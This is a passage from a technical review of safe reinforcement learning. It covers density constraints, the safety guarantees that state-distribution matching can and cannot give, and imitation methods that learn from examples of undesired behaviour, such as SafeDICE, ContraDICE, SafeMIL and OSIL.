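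Setting the cap to zero does not reliably keep the agent out of U in this version of matching. If the agent only maximised reward, any multiplier above 9 would keep it out completely. With the entropy term, the crossing rate is positive at every finite multiplier, so the multiplier would have to grow without bound. Prohibiting U entirely requires either an exact zero in the target, which brings the numerical problems already described, or a separate mechanism that blocks the unsafe actions.

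The meaning of a numerical limit also depends on which density it applies to. Qin and colleagues use a discounted sum of visits without dividing by its total, so a limit of 0.001 in their formula is not the same as 0.1% of the agent's time. Discounting also gives late violations less weight. With γ = 0.99, a visit to U at step 200 counts 0.13 times as much as one at the start. A designer who cares equally about every step should use the finite-episode marginal or correct for the discounting. Neither Qin and colleagues nor the founding papers on state matching tested density limits combined with matching.

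### How well density limits worked

Qin and colleagues compared their method with CPO, PCPO and RCPO, three established algorithms that limit expected cost. CPO and PCPO restrict each policy update so that it satisfies the constraint, while RCPO automatically adjusts a penalty in the reward. For the comparison, they converted the density limits into cost limits for these algorithms. They averaged most results over 10 training runs and presented the main comparisons as graphs, without tables of values.

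One test routed electric vehicles through Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. At each intersection a vehicle chose a direction, and at a station it also chose how long to charge. It lost reward in proportion to the distance it drove and gained 10 points at its destination. One set of limits kept vehicles from running low on energy, and another capped the density of vehicles at each station. The two conflict because longer charging keeps batteries fuller but makes the stations more crowded.

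Qin and colleagues simulated one vehicle at a time and added up the visits over 2,000 episodes, which they treat as equivalent to 2,000 vehicles. All four methods kept enough energy in the batteries. Only the density method kept the stations within their limits, and it also earned the highest reward. (The simulation had no queues or other interactions between vehicles, so the cap applies to average use and does not guarantee that a station is free at a given moment.)

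Five more tasks came from standard benchmarks. In three, a simple point or a four-legged robot had to collect objects or follow a circle. In the other two, from the Safety-Gym collection, a simulated car had to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards. The density method generally earned more reward than the other methods while respecting the limits. With the four-legged robot, it trailed PCPO for the first 400 iterations and then overtook it. After 600 iterations, all four methods had settled close to the constraint threshold. Qin and colleagues translated the benchmarks' ordinary cost limits into density limits. The tasks did not need the new form of constraint, so any advantage must come from the training procedure.

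For an electric motor that had to follow a changing speed, the limit applied to high-temperature states. The density method let the motor heat up as the demand grew, then reduced the power until the motor cooled, even though the required speed was still high. RCPO stopped increasing the power but did not reduce it, so the motor stayed hot and broke the limit.

The clearest results come from a delivery network in which vans had to visit every service point often enough, so the limits were minimum densities. Qin and colleagues compared their algorithm with a version that differed only in updating the multipliers by random search. With 10 service points and a minimum density of 0.1, the original rule found a valid policy in 1.35 seconds and random search took 164 seconds. With 100 points and a minimum of 0.5, the original rule took 154 seconds, while random search found no valid policy in the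 600 seconds allowed. The update rule is clearly useful when there are many limits, but this test did not compare density limits with cost limits.

### Density limits and cost limits

The usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning assigns a cost to each state or action and limits the expected total. According to the survey of constrained methods, this is the most common form of safety constraint, and one that must hold at every time step is the strictest. Qin and colleagues show that an expected-cost limit is a special case of a limit on density, because the expected total cost equals

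Σ_s ρ_π(s) c(s)

where ρ_π is their discounted sum of visits and c(s) is the cost of state s. If c is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere, this is simply the density of U as a whole. For one unsafe region, a density cap and an ordinary cost limit are therefore the same constraint.

The experiment that most closely resembles marking an unsafe region, reported in the appendix, is consistent with this. A simulated Mars rover has to travel from one area to another while limiting its time in a dangerous area. RCPO and the density method both respected the limit and used similar amounts of energy. A reinforcement learning algorithm without the constraint minimised only energy use.

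Density limits are more useful when many states each need a separate limit. With cost limits, the 137 charging stations would need 137 cost functions, each with its own value function to estimate the expected cost, and a continuous space would need infinitely many cost functions. The density method handles all the limits with one density estimate and one function for each kind of multiplier.

For safety, however, limits on single states can be misleading. If U has 50 cells, each capped at 0.001, the agent may still spend 5% of its time there. Bounding the total means limiting the sum of the densities over U, which is again the ordinary cost limit. Qin and colleagues claim that density constraints remove the need to design and tune a cost function. That is an advantage for complicated requirements, but a cost of 1 inside a known unsafe region needs no tuning either. Both approaches require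 drawing the boundary of the region and choosing a threshold.

In continuous spaces, Qin and colleagues estimate the state density with kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded state with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps up. If the bumps are wider than the unsafe region U, some of the time the agent spends inside U is counted as time outside it, and the estimate for U is too low. The algorithm also stores its multipliers only at sampled states and interpolates between them, so a narrow hazard between two samples may never get its own multiplier. Both problems are worst for small, sharply bounded dangers such as the edge of a staircase.

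More recent work still uses the connection between density and cost, mostly as linear constraints. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy by the probability of each state and action at each time step, which avoids the discounting problem. The safety requirements then become finitely many linear inequalities, and the safe distributions form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Any average of safe distributions is therefore also safe. But an average can satisfy the inequalities even when one of its policies does not, as with the one policy in a hundred that always crosses U.

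*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), a paper on safe learning from recorded data, divides state-action pairs into those below and those above a cost threshold and relates the policy's expected cost to its occupancy of the high-cost pairs. If no pair costs more than C_max, the average cost per step is at most the threshold plus C_max times the share of time spent in high-cost pairs. Keeping that share small therefore keeps the average cost low, even if the designer knows only roughly how bad each unsafe state is.

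*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets an upper bound on the probability of reaching any unsafe state within a given number of steps, however long the agent would then stay there. This limit also covers systems in which no policy can avoid the unsafe states with certainty, where an exact zero under reverse KL gives no guidance. In the A-B example, it is interchangeable with a limit on time spent in unsafe states, because every crossing lasts exactly one step. If crossings vary in length, a limit on time can permit many short ones.

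## What a state distribution leaves out, and what a good match guarantees

A limit on the time an agent spends in an unsafe region U does not determine how many episodes enter U. Suppose episodes last T = 100 steps and a policy spends 1% of its time in U. Every episode might enter U for a single step, or one episode in a hundred might start in U and stay there to the end while the other 99 never enter it. In both cases ρ_π(U) = 0.01, and the share of time spent in each of the other states can also be the same.

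Which policy is worse depends on the danger. At the edge of a staircase, one step can cause a fall, so the brief visits are far more dangerous. If U is a motor temperature that does damage only after many steps, the brief visits may be harmless.

### Order, timing and actions

A state distribution also leaves out the order of events. A hospital robot that spends half its time at the sink and half at a patient's bed can have the same distribution whether it disinfects its gripper before touching the patient or afterwards. Timing is left out too. A delivery robot that blocks a corridor for 5 steps in 100 has the same distribution whether the corridor is empty or there is an evacuation, unless the state includes the people in the corridor. The distribution may also fail to distinguish between actions. If the state contains only the position of a glass at each step, setting the glass down and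 dropping it may produce the same distribution.

Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert who moves clockwise around a circle and a learner who moves counterclockwise. Both spend the same share of time at every point, but the learner does the opposite of what the expert showed. Ghasemipour and colleagues concede in a footnote that state marginal matching is not an imitation learning algorithm, because it is easy to construct two different policies with identical state marginals. They also credit state matching with the success of adversarial imitation, but the methods in their comparison matched state-action pairs, so those methods also had information about the expert's actions.

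A richer state removes some of the ambiguity. If the state includes velocity, travelling in opposite directions around the circle produces different states. The simulated robots in the usual benchmarks have velocities in their states, which may be one reason state matching works well on them. If a designer keeps only the x-y position, this ambiguity remains.

### From time share to episode risk

Despite these gaps, the state marginal does limit how often episodes enter U. Let N be the number of steps that an episode spends in U. Its expected value is T·ρ_π(U). An episode that enters U has N of at least 1, and N can never exceed T. Therefore

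ρ_π(U) ≤ P(an episode enters U) ≤ T·ρ_π(U)

The two policies above reach the two ends of this range, 1% and 100%, so no tighter bound follows from ρ_π(U) and T alone. If the designer knows that every visit lasts at least k steps, the upper bound falls to T·ρ_π(U)/k.

If ρ_π(U) is zero, no episode enters U, regardless of the order and timing of the states the policy visits. This is the strongest safety statement that a state marginal supports. In a continuous space, it requires the total probability of the region to be zero. If the share is small but positive, the risk per episode depends heavily on episode length. With T = 1,000, guaranteeing an episode risk of at most 0.1% requires a time share of at most one in a million.

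The discounted distribution d_π gives a weaker bound. A visit at step t, counting from zero, adds only (1 − γ)γ^t to d_π(U), so

P(an episode enters U by step k) ≤ d_π(U) / ((1 − γ)γ^k)

With γ = 0.99 and d_π(U) = 10⁻⁶, the risk of entering U is at most 0.027% by step 100 and 1.5% by step 500. Beyond about step 916 the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A tighter calculation would not fix this, because a policy that enters U for one step at step 1,000 of every run has d_π(U) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷. If d_π(U) is exactly zero, the policy still cannot enter U at any step, since every γ^t is positive. GAIL and SMODICE match discounted distributions, so only this weaker bound applies to them on long runs.

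### From a divergence to a guarantee

A user of state matching normally knows the target and has some estimate of the divergence, but does not know ρ_π(U). To get from one to the other, merge all states into two groups, U and everything else. Merging states can never increase a KL divergence. With q = ρ_π(U) and ε = p*(U), this gives

q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(ρ_π || p*)

Suppose the target gives U a probability of 10⁻⁶ and training reaches a reverse KL of 0.02, which most people would call a close match. The inequality then allows q to be as large as 0.0029, about 2,900 times the target probability. For T = 100, the upper bound on episode risk is 29%, compared with 0.01% if the policy matched the target exactly.

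The next table gives the upper bound on the episode risk for T = 100:

| Reverse KL | p*(U) = 10⁻⁶ | p*(U) = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 29% | 10% |
| 0.002 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.0002 | 0.63% | 0.13% |

A tenfold better match helps more than a millionfold lower target density, because ε enters only through its logarithm, which q multiplies.

Pinsker's inequality, the standard way to turn a KL divergence into a difference in probabilities, gives a weaker bound because it doesn't use the fact that p*(U) is small. It limits the difference for any set of states to √(KL/2), which is 0.1 for a KL of 0.02. The agent might then spend a tenth of its time in U, and multiplying by T = 100 gives a useless bound, above 100%. None of the divergences in the table is small enough for Pinsker's inequality to give a bound below 100%.

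The other divergences also allow more time in U. With a forward KL of 0.02, the agent can spend about 2.0% of its time in U even if the target gives U exactly zero. A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.02 allows about 5.7% under the textbook definition, which halves the sum of the two KL terms, and about 2.9% under Ho and Ermon's, which does not. By contrast, if the target gives U exactly zero, any finite reverse KL guarantees that the agent never enters U.

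That guarantee needs the true divergence, which training only estimates. A safety argument needs an upper bound on the divergence, but a discriminator gives a lower bound. Ghasemipour and colleagues give the general inequality in their appendix, where the best value that a limited class of networks can reach is a lower bound on the f-divergence. If the discriminator doesn't detect rare visits to U, the estimated divergence will be low even though the distributions match poorly on U.

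The guarantee also covers only regions that the matched features can describe.

Counting how many test episodes enter U is usually a more efficient check than estimating a divergence. If a policy never enters U in 1,000 independent episodes, the probability that an episode enters U is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The episodes must be run in a simulator or some other place where entering U does no harm.

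### One run and the average over runs

The state marginal averages over all the episodes that a policy might produce, but an owner who switches a robot on gets one episode at a time. Let d be the distribution of time within one episode. With reverse KL, the two levels are related by an exact identity:

E[KL(d || p*)] = KL(ρ_π || p*) + E[KL(d || ρ_π)]

The average mismatch of single runs equals the mismatch of their average distribution plus a term for how much the runs differ from each other. For the cleaning robot that picks one room per episode in the proportions 60/30/10, the mismatch of the average distribution is 0, but the average mismatch of single runs is 0.90.

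In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) studied this gap for a wide class of objectives that depend on the state distribution. They point out that people often train a robot in a simulator and then judge it by a single real-world episode, in which a policy that is best on average may behave badly or unsafely.

The gap disappears when the objective is a weighted sum of time shares, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Expected time in U is such a sum. Mutti and colleagues therefore list problems with a linear constraint among the unaffected ones, but their constraint applies to the average over runs. A rule that every run must satisfy is stricter, and researchers have studied such rules since the 1980s.

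In their imitation experiment, an expert spent 1/3 of its time in one state and 2/3 in another, and the learner had episodes of 12 steps. They computed two policies exactly and ran each 1,000 times. The policy that was best for single runs could use the whole episode history, and it matched the expert's proportions exactly in every run. The policy that was best on average saw only the current state, and some of its runs missed those proportions.

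In a simplified version where the agent can choose either state freely at each step, choosing the rarer one with probability 1/3 matches the expert on average, but only 24% of episodes contain exactly four visits to it. A policy with memory can count its visits and make exactly four in every episode.

Mutti and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss from optimising the average when only n episodes will take place. With S states and an objective F that changes by at most L times the total change in the distribution, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

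4LT √(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

They argue that this bound is informative in practice, but the experiments only show that a gap exists. For 2 states, 12 steps and δ = 0.05, a single episode gives a bound of about 250L, although no two distributions can differ in F by more than 2L. The bound falls below 2L only after roughly 16,000 episodes. KL divergence also has no finite L when some time shares can be zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover their imitation objective.

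Matching each run separately can make a policy enter U more often. In the earlier example, the target puts 1% of time in U and T = 100. A run matches this target exactly only if it spends one step in U, so the best policy under per-run matching enters U in every episode. The policy with rare long visits enters U a hundred times less often, but it scores worse because its average mismatch is 0.056 per run. Per-run matching therefore makes it even more important that the target assigns exactly zero probability to unsafe regions.

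### Later work on single runs

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the gap fades when episodes are infinitely long. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) showed in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that this depends on whether the state distribution is discounted or a long-run average. With discounting, the gap remains because the early steps get most of the weight, so even a long run is effectively a small sample. With long-run averages, the gap vanishes if every policy eventually settles in a single set of states, but it can persist if different runs can settle permanently in different sets.

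Santos and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent moves from the starting state to one of two others and stays there forever. Irreversible accidents have the same structure if they happen in some runs but not others. In such cases, a longer run does not bring the share of time the agent spends in each state closer to the average across runs.

Optimising for a single run is hard. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given score is NP-hard, even for smooth, convex objectives. This means that no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time.

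Their practical method gives the agent a running record of how much weight each state-action pair has accumulated so far in the run. Before every step, a tree search simulates possible continuations, with 4,000 iterations per step. They tested it on a small constructed example and three standard benchmarks, with 10 runs per setting. The score is the squared distance between the occupancy of one run and the expert's, so lower is better:

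| Environment | Random policy | Best policy on average | Planning for the single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Planning for the single run helped in three of the four cases and made no difference on Taxi. The discount factor was 0.9, which puts 90% of the weight on about the first 22 steps, so the results cover only fairly short behaviour. The method also needs a simulator to search in, and Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the running record may become too large to be practical when there are many states and actions.

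In 2026, "optimising the state distribution" could still mean optimising either the average over runs or the distribution in a single run. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the running record to objectives that account for risk, and proves that the record contains all the history an optimal agent needs. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines its objective on the expected discounted occupancy, which is an average over runs.

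### What to add, and what it costs

**Transitions.** A method can match pairs of successive states instead of single states. This separates the two directions around the circle, and it also gives a better safety bound:

P(an episode enters U) ≤ P(it starts in U) + E[number of moves from outside U into U]

The bound counts entries into U instead of steps spent there. It gives 100% for the policy with brief visits and 1% for the policy with rare long visits, both exact. It is loose only if the same episode enters U more than once.

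Matching transitions rather than states requires the learner to be able to make the expert's transitions. Burnwal and colleagues note that a learner with different dynamics may not be able to, so someone must first identify which transitions are feasible. For example, a slow robot cannot move as far in one step as a fast expert, though it could visit the same places in the same proportions. Writing a target by hand also becomes harder, since 1,000 states have up to a million ordered pairs. A transition distribution still does not distinguish between two actions that lead to the same next state.

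**Actions.** An occupancy measure determines the policy, so a learner that exactly matches an expert's distribution of state-action pairs also enters U in the same share of episodes. This holds only if the expert and the learner each use one fixed rule for choosing actions at every step of every episode, so it doesn't cover a learner that draws one of several stored policies for each episode.

An imitator can match a demonstrator's actions only if those actions were recorded and mean the same thing for both bodies. In *Co-Imitation*, Rajani, Arndt and colleagues (2022) taught a simulated humanoid from recordings of human walking, jogging and kicking, while also adjusting the humanoid's body. They matched distributions over shared features of the state because the human's actions may be unobservable, the two state spaces can differ, and the two bodies respond differently to movement commands.

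**Time.** The designer can specify when states should occur by giving a separate distribution for each step. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines occupancy this way for episodes of fixed length. Using separate distributions multiplies the size of the target by T, the number of steps, and a learner that does everything correctly but slightly late fails to match the target at many steps.

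Recording the time step along with the state does not tighten the upper bound on episode risk, because summing the probabilities of being in U at each step gives T·ρ_π(U) again. If the brief visits happen at a uniformly random step, both example policies have a 1% chance of being in U at every step, so even knowing the exact state distribution at each step would not distinguish them.

Including the full history of the episode in the state removes all ambiguity about order. Mutti and colleagues do this to turn the single-run problem into an ordinary one, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With 10 states and 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of states. The running record of visits is easier to update, but in the worst case it leaves just as many possibilities to handle.

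To track a known safety rule, the state only needs to include a small piece of history. The designer can add a flag that switches on when the agent enters U and stays on until the episode ends. The probability that the flag is on at the end is exactly the episode risk. Each flag at most doubles the number of states, so ten independent flags can multiply it by 1,024. The designer also has to know each rule before training, so a flag for "has disinfected the gripper" would solve the hospital robot's problem only if someone had thought of it by then.

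### What kinds of preference a state distribution can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks an ordinary reward can capture when a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. According to a summary by Mutti and colleagues, each of these three kinds includes tasks that no such reward can express. Objectives that are convex functions of the state distribution cover more tasks of each kind, but not all of them.

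Fitting a single target distribution is more restrictive than choosing an arbitrary function of the state distribution. Suppose a building manager would accept a robot that always parks on the left or one that always parks on the right, but not one that varies from day to day. An f-divergence is convex, so the average of two equally good distributions is at least as good as either. No target can therefore make both acceptable robots optimal without also making a mixture of the two optimal. An ordinary reward on states has the same limitation.

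Objectives based on the average are weak at ranking trajectories. Two policies with the same ρ_π get the same score, so the objective cannot favour the hospital robot that disinfects before the visit over one that disinfects after it. Single-run objectives, which Mutti and colleagues describe as naturally suited to ranking trajectories, can distinguish runs that divide their time differently. But a run's state distribution still ignores order, so these objectives also give the two robots the same score.

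Single-run objectives also lose some ability to rank policies. Santos and colleagues show that some deterministic policy is always among the best for a single run, provided it can use the history. For example, a guard robot may have time to visit only one building per night and need to choose it unpredictably, in the proportions 60/30/10. A target for the average over runs can require this split, but under a single-run objective, a policy that always visits the same building is among the best.

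## Learning from examples of what to avoid

When a target distribution is given as a set of example states, the samples alone are not enough to tell why a state is missing. A cleaning robot's recordings may contain no states on the stairs because it could fall there, and none in the guest room because nobody needed that room cleaned. A state the expert rarely visits can also be missing by chance.

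A designer can forbid the stairs by hand, with zero density or a density limit, but has to think of them first. The designer can instead collect non-preferred demonstrations, which are recordings of behaviour to avoid. A few recorded falls would show that the stairs, unlike the guest room, should be avoided. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDICE* that such recordings often exist already, for example black-box data from crashed cars or chatbot output that users have reported as toxic.

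### Subtracting bad behaviour from a mixture

SafeDICE learns from a few recordings labelled as bad and many unlabelled recordings that mix good and bad behaviour. It needs no labelled good examples, rewards or safety costs, and it never runs a policy in the environment. Like GAIL, it works with discounted distributions over state-action pairs.

Jang and colleagues reject the obvious approach of maximising the KL divergence between the policy and the bad examples, because this divergence has no upper bound. It becomes infinite once the agent visits a single state-action pair that the bad examples lack, even one irrelevant to the task.

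They subtract instead. Let d_P, d_N and d_U be the distributions of the preferred, non-preferred and unlabelled behaviour, and let m be the share of bad behaviour in the unlabelled data. Then

d_U = (1 − m) d_P + m d_N, so d_P = (d_U − m d_N) / (1 − m)

Take an invented robot whose unlabelled recordings are 80% careful and 20% careless:

| Behaviour | Hall | Ramp | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (unknown to the method) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
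| Careless (labelled examples) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Unlabelled mixture | 62% | 28% | 10% |

Subtracting a fifth of the careless row from the mixture leaves 56%, 24% and 0%. Dividing by 0.8 gives the careful row.

The share m is also unknown. Jang and colleagues set it to the smallest value of d_U/d_N over all state-action pairs, which is the largest m for which d_U − m·d_N is never negative. In the example the ratios are 2.07, 1.4 and 0.2, so this gives m = 0.2, the correct value.

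This method is exact if the bad examples include a state that careful behaviour never visits. Otherwise it subtracts too much. Let ε be the smallest value of d_P/d_N. Jang and colleagues state that the total variation distance between the true and estimated d_P is at most ε/(1 + ε), but it can reach ε. For example, with two states, d_P = (0.5, 0.5) and d_N = (1, 0), ε and the error are both 0.5, while the stated bound is 1/3. For small ε the two bounds are nearly equal. The error is also on the cautious side. If careful robots spent 5% of their time on the stairs, the estimate would still give the stairs zero probability.

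With real data, the ratios have to be estimated. The smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, which would leave some bad behaviour in the result. Dividing by 1 − m also magnifies errors. If only 3% of the unlabelled data is good, the division turns an error of 0.1 percentage points into one of 3.3 points.

The rest of the training follows the same three stages as SMODICE, with log(d_P/d_U) as the fixed reward. This reward comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish the labelled bad pairs from the unlabelled ones.

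Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on tasks from two benchmarks with safety constraints, the Real-World RL suite and Safety Gym. They report that it satisfied these constraints better than four baselines without losing reward. Later tests by other groups were less favourable.

### Good runs and bad runs together

*UNIQ* (2024) returned to the idea of maximising the distance from an undesired policy and used unlabelled data to approximate the objective. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, added labelled good runs. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

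KL(d || d_good) − α KL(d || d_bad)

over the state-action distribution d of the policy. The weight α sets how strongly the bad examples repel the policy.

A difference of two convex functions is not convex in general, but this one is if α is at most 1. Written out, it equals

(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_good − α log d_bad)

The second sum is linear in d, and the first is convex when α ≤ 1. At α = 1 the first sum vanishes, leaving the ordinary problem of maximising the reward log(d_good/d_bad). Above 1 the objective favours policies that concentrate on as few pairs as possible, and convex methods no longer apply. Hoang and colleagues note that other f-divergences may not give a convex objective even for small α.

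For α below 1, the objective is also a form of ordinary distribution matching, which a short calculation shows. Define the target

p* = (d_good / d_bad^α)^(1/(1−α)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the logarithm of p* and substituting gives

KL(d || d_good) − α KL(d || d_bad) = (1 − α) KL(d || p*) − (1 − α) log Z

Z does not depend on the policy, so attracting the policy to one set of examples and repelling it from another is equivalent to reverse-KL matching of a single target.

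With α = 0.5 the target is proportional to d_good²/d_bad. If two states have the same good density and one has ten times the bad density, that one gets a tenth of the target density. The weight α affects the good preferences as well:

| α | Effect of ten times the bad density | Effect of half the good density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.5 |
| 0.1 | × 0.77 | × 0.46 |
| 0.5 | × 0.1 | × 0.25 |
| 0.8 | × 0.0001 | × 0.03 |
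| 0.9 | × 10⁻⁹ | × 0.001 |

Suppose the good runs divide their time 60/30/10 among three rooms and the bad runs divide theirs evenly, so the bad runs give no reason to prefer any room. With α = 0.5, the target still becomes 78/20/2, because squaring the good runs' proportions exaggerates the differences between them. A designer who cares about the proportions should keep α small or correct for this.

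The target also has the weakness of low densities, which discourage visits to a state but do not forbid them. The target density of a bad state is positive unless d_good is zero there.

ContraDICE trains on recorded data in three stages. Two discriminators first compare the good and the bad runs with the pool of recordings. Their outputs are then combined into the score

Ψ = log(d_good/d_U) − α log(d_bad/d_U)

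where d_U is the distribution of the good and unlabelled recordings together. Finally, the method learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the long-term value of an action, and the policy clones recorded actions with weights proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is a temperature.

The exact problem for Q contains an exponential that can make training unstable. Hoang and colleagues replace it with a linear lower bound and add a quadratic term that keeps the implied rewards from diverging. These changes alter the solution, so the formula for p*, which describes the ideal objective, only approximates the trained policy's behaviour.

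ContraDICE's theory uses state-action pairs, but in the detailed pseudocode both discriminators take only the next state as input. In practice, ContraDICE therefore evaluates an action by the state it leads to, which makes it closer to state marginal matching than the theory is.

### What bad examples added

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets of simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each had one labelled good trajectory, 10 or 25 labelled bad ones, and a larger unlabelled set that mixed 1 to 100 good trajectories with others of the same kind as the bad ones. They averaged scores over five training runs, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and about 100 is an expert.

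| Method | Labelled examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | good and bad | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | good | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | good | 56.6 |
| Cloning the unlabelled data | none | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | good | 21.2 |
| SafeDICE | bad | 19.5 |

The first two rows differ only in the bad examples, so comparing them shows the effect of those examples most clearly. The gain varied between datasets. On one for Relocate, a task in which a hand moves an object, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, but on one for opening a door it rose only from an already high 104.7 to 105.0.

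SafeDICE did worse than plain behavioural cloning, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It was given no good trajectories, and good behaviour was rare in most of the unlabelled sets, so its formula divided by a small number.

The scores measure task performance, not safety, and the "bad" runs were random, mediocre or imperfect human attempts at the task. The experiment shows that examples of poor work can improve an imitator, but it does not show that examples of accidents make one safe.

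### Inferring a safety cost

Two later methods learn from runs that do the task well but break safety rules. They use these runs to estimate a safety cost, then search the unlabelled data for low-cost behaviour.

Labelling a whole run as bad does not identify the dangerous step. A driver who runs a red light may have driven normally for the rest of the trip. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) therefore compares groups of run fragments. It draws 128 short fragments from the bad runs and 128 from the unlabelled runs, adds up the estimated cost in each group, and trains a network so that the bad group's total is higher. Individual fragments may be harmless, but the bad group should contain more risky steps on average.

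The policy then clones the unlabelled runs, weighting each by exp(−estimated cost/0.5). Each extra point of estimated cost multiplies a run's weight by about 0.14. The weight never reaches zero, so the policy still learns a little from the worst runs.

The tests used 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trajectories on each of six tasks. In three, a simulated robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the others, a point-like robot had to circle, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table gives the average cost per episode minus that of a reference policy, which COptiDICE, a constrained method, learned from the true rewards and costs. T-REX-WBC learns a reward that ranks unlabelled trajectories above bad ones.

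| Task | Cloning | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Button | −10.7 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks and clearly lost to T-REX-WBC on Circle. Its return was between 0.87 and 1.46 times the reference policy's, after subtracting the return of random behaviour from both. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline. They subtract the reference policy's cost from each method's cost before taking the ratio, so the figure depends on the choice of reference. On Ant the ratio is about 30, but if the reference policy's cost were 20 per episode,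 the ratio of the full costs would be 2.2.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, drop the assumption that the unlabelled runs are either safe or unsafe. Their unlabelled data contain every run with more than half the maximum reward, whatever its cost. OSIL also learns a cost by ranking bad runs above unlabelled ones, with an extra training term that gives nearby steps of a run similar internal representations. It then trains a second network to predict the long-term cost of each action. The policy minimises

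cloning loss + penalty weight × predicted long-term cost

SafeMIL only reweights whole runs, whereas OSIL can train the policy to choose a safer action than the recorded one. OSIL's derivation starts from an explicit cost limit, but the limit does not appear in the final loss. The loss instead contains a penalty whose weight adapts during training and whose scale the designer has to tune. Even if the limit remained, it would not correspond to a number of collisions, because the learned cost has no physical unit.

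On the same six tasks, OSIL achieved competitive returns, and its costs came close to those of a reference method with access to the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report nearly 2.8 times better safety than the best baseline, averaged over the tasks. They present the results as graphs and do not compare OSIL with SafeMIL, although the same three researchers developed both methods.

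The OSIL experiments also compared training with the learned cost to training with the true cost. Performance was nearly the same on the speed-limit tasks, but the true cost worked better on Circle. On Goal and Button, policies trained with the learned cost kept costs low but earned less reward, probably because the network had marked some harmless behaviour as risky.

SafeDICE performed about as well as plain cloning in most of these tests. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the unlabelled data contain only good and bad behaviour, with nothing in between. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the unlabelled set in the SafeMIL tests did consist of runs from the lowest and highest quarters of cost, and SafeDICE still did worse than cloning on three of the six tasks, though only slightly on two of them.

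### Choosing among the four methods

The next table compares the data and results. For SafeDICE, it uses the SafeMIL tests because they report both return and cost on the same scale.

| Method | Labelled runs | Unlabelled runs | Return | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | bad | good and bad | 0.88 to 1.75 times the reference | 11 below to 143 above the reference |
| ContraDICE | good and bad | mixed quality | 94.1, with an expert at about 100 | not measured in the main tests |
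| SafeMIL | bad | good and bad | 0.87 to 1.46 times the reference | 10 below to 39 above the reference |
| OSIL | bad | successful, at any cost | competitive with the baselines | close to its reference |

A learner cannot infer the task from bad examples alone. SafeDICE, SafeMIL and OSIL infer it from the unlabelled data, which must therefore contain many successful runs. ContraDICE needs only a little good behaviour in the unlabelled data, but it also needs at least one run labelled as good. For safety, the evidence favours OSIL and SafeMIL, though it comes from their own developers and is limited to six simulated tasks.

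None of the four methods was designed to match a distribution over states alone. SafeDICE and ContraDICE use state-action pairs in their theory, while SafeMIL and OSIL learn from labels on whole trajectories. The subtraction and division formulas for a target would also work with state densities. But if the bad runs visit the same states as the good ones and differ only in their actions, state densities cannot distinguish them.

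### Negative examples for a spatial distribution

The method in this group most similar to state matching comes from ergodic control, which plans a robot's movement so that the time it spends in each part of a space follows a given distribution. *Ergodic imitation* (Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2021) applies ergodic control to demonstrations of what to do and what not to do.

The usual measure, which goes back to Mathew and Mezić in 2011, describes both the target and the trajectory as sums of waves, from broad to fine:

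E = Σ_k Λ_k (c_k − φ_k)²

Here φ_k is the strength of wave k in the target, c_k is the average of wave k along the robot's path, and the weights Λ_k shrink as the waves become finer. The measure is computed for each run separately, not for the average over runs.

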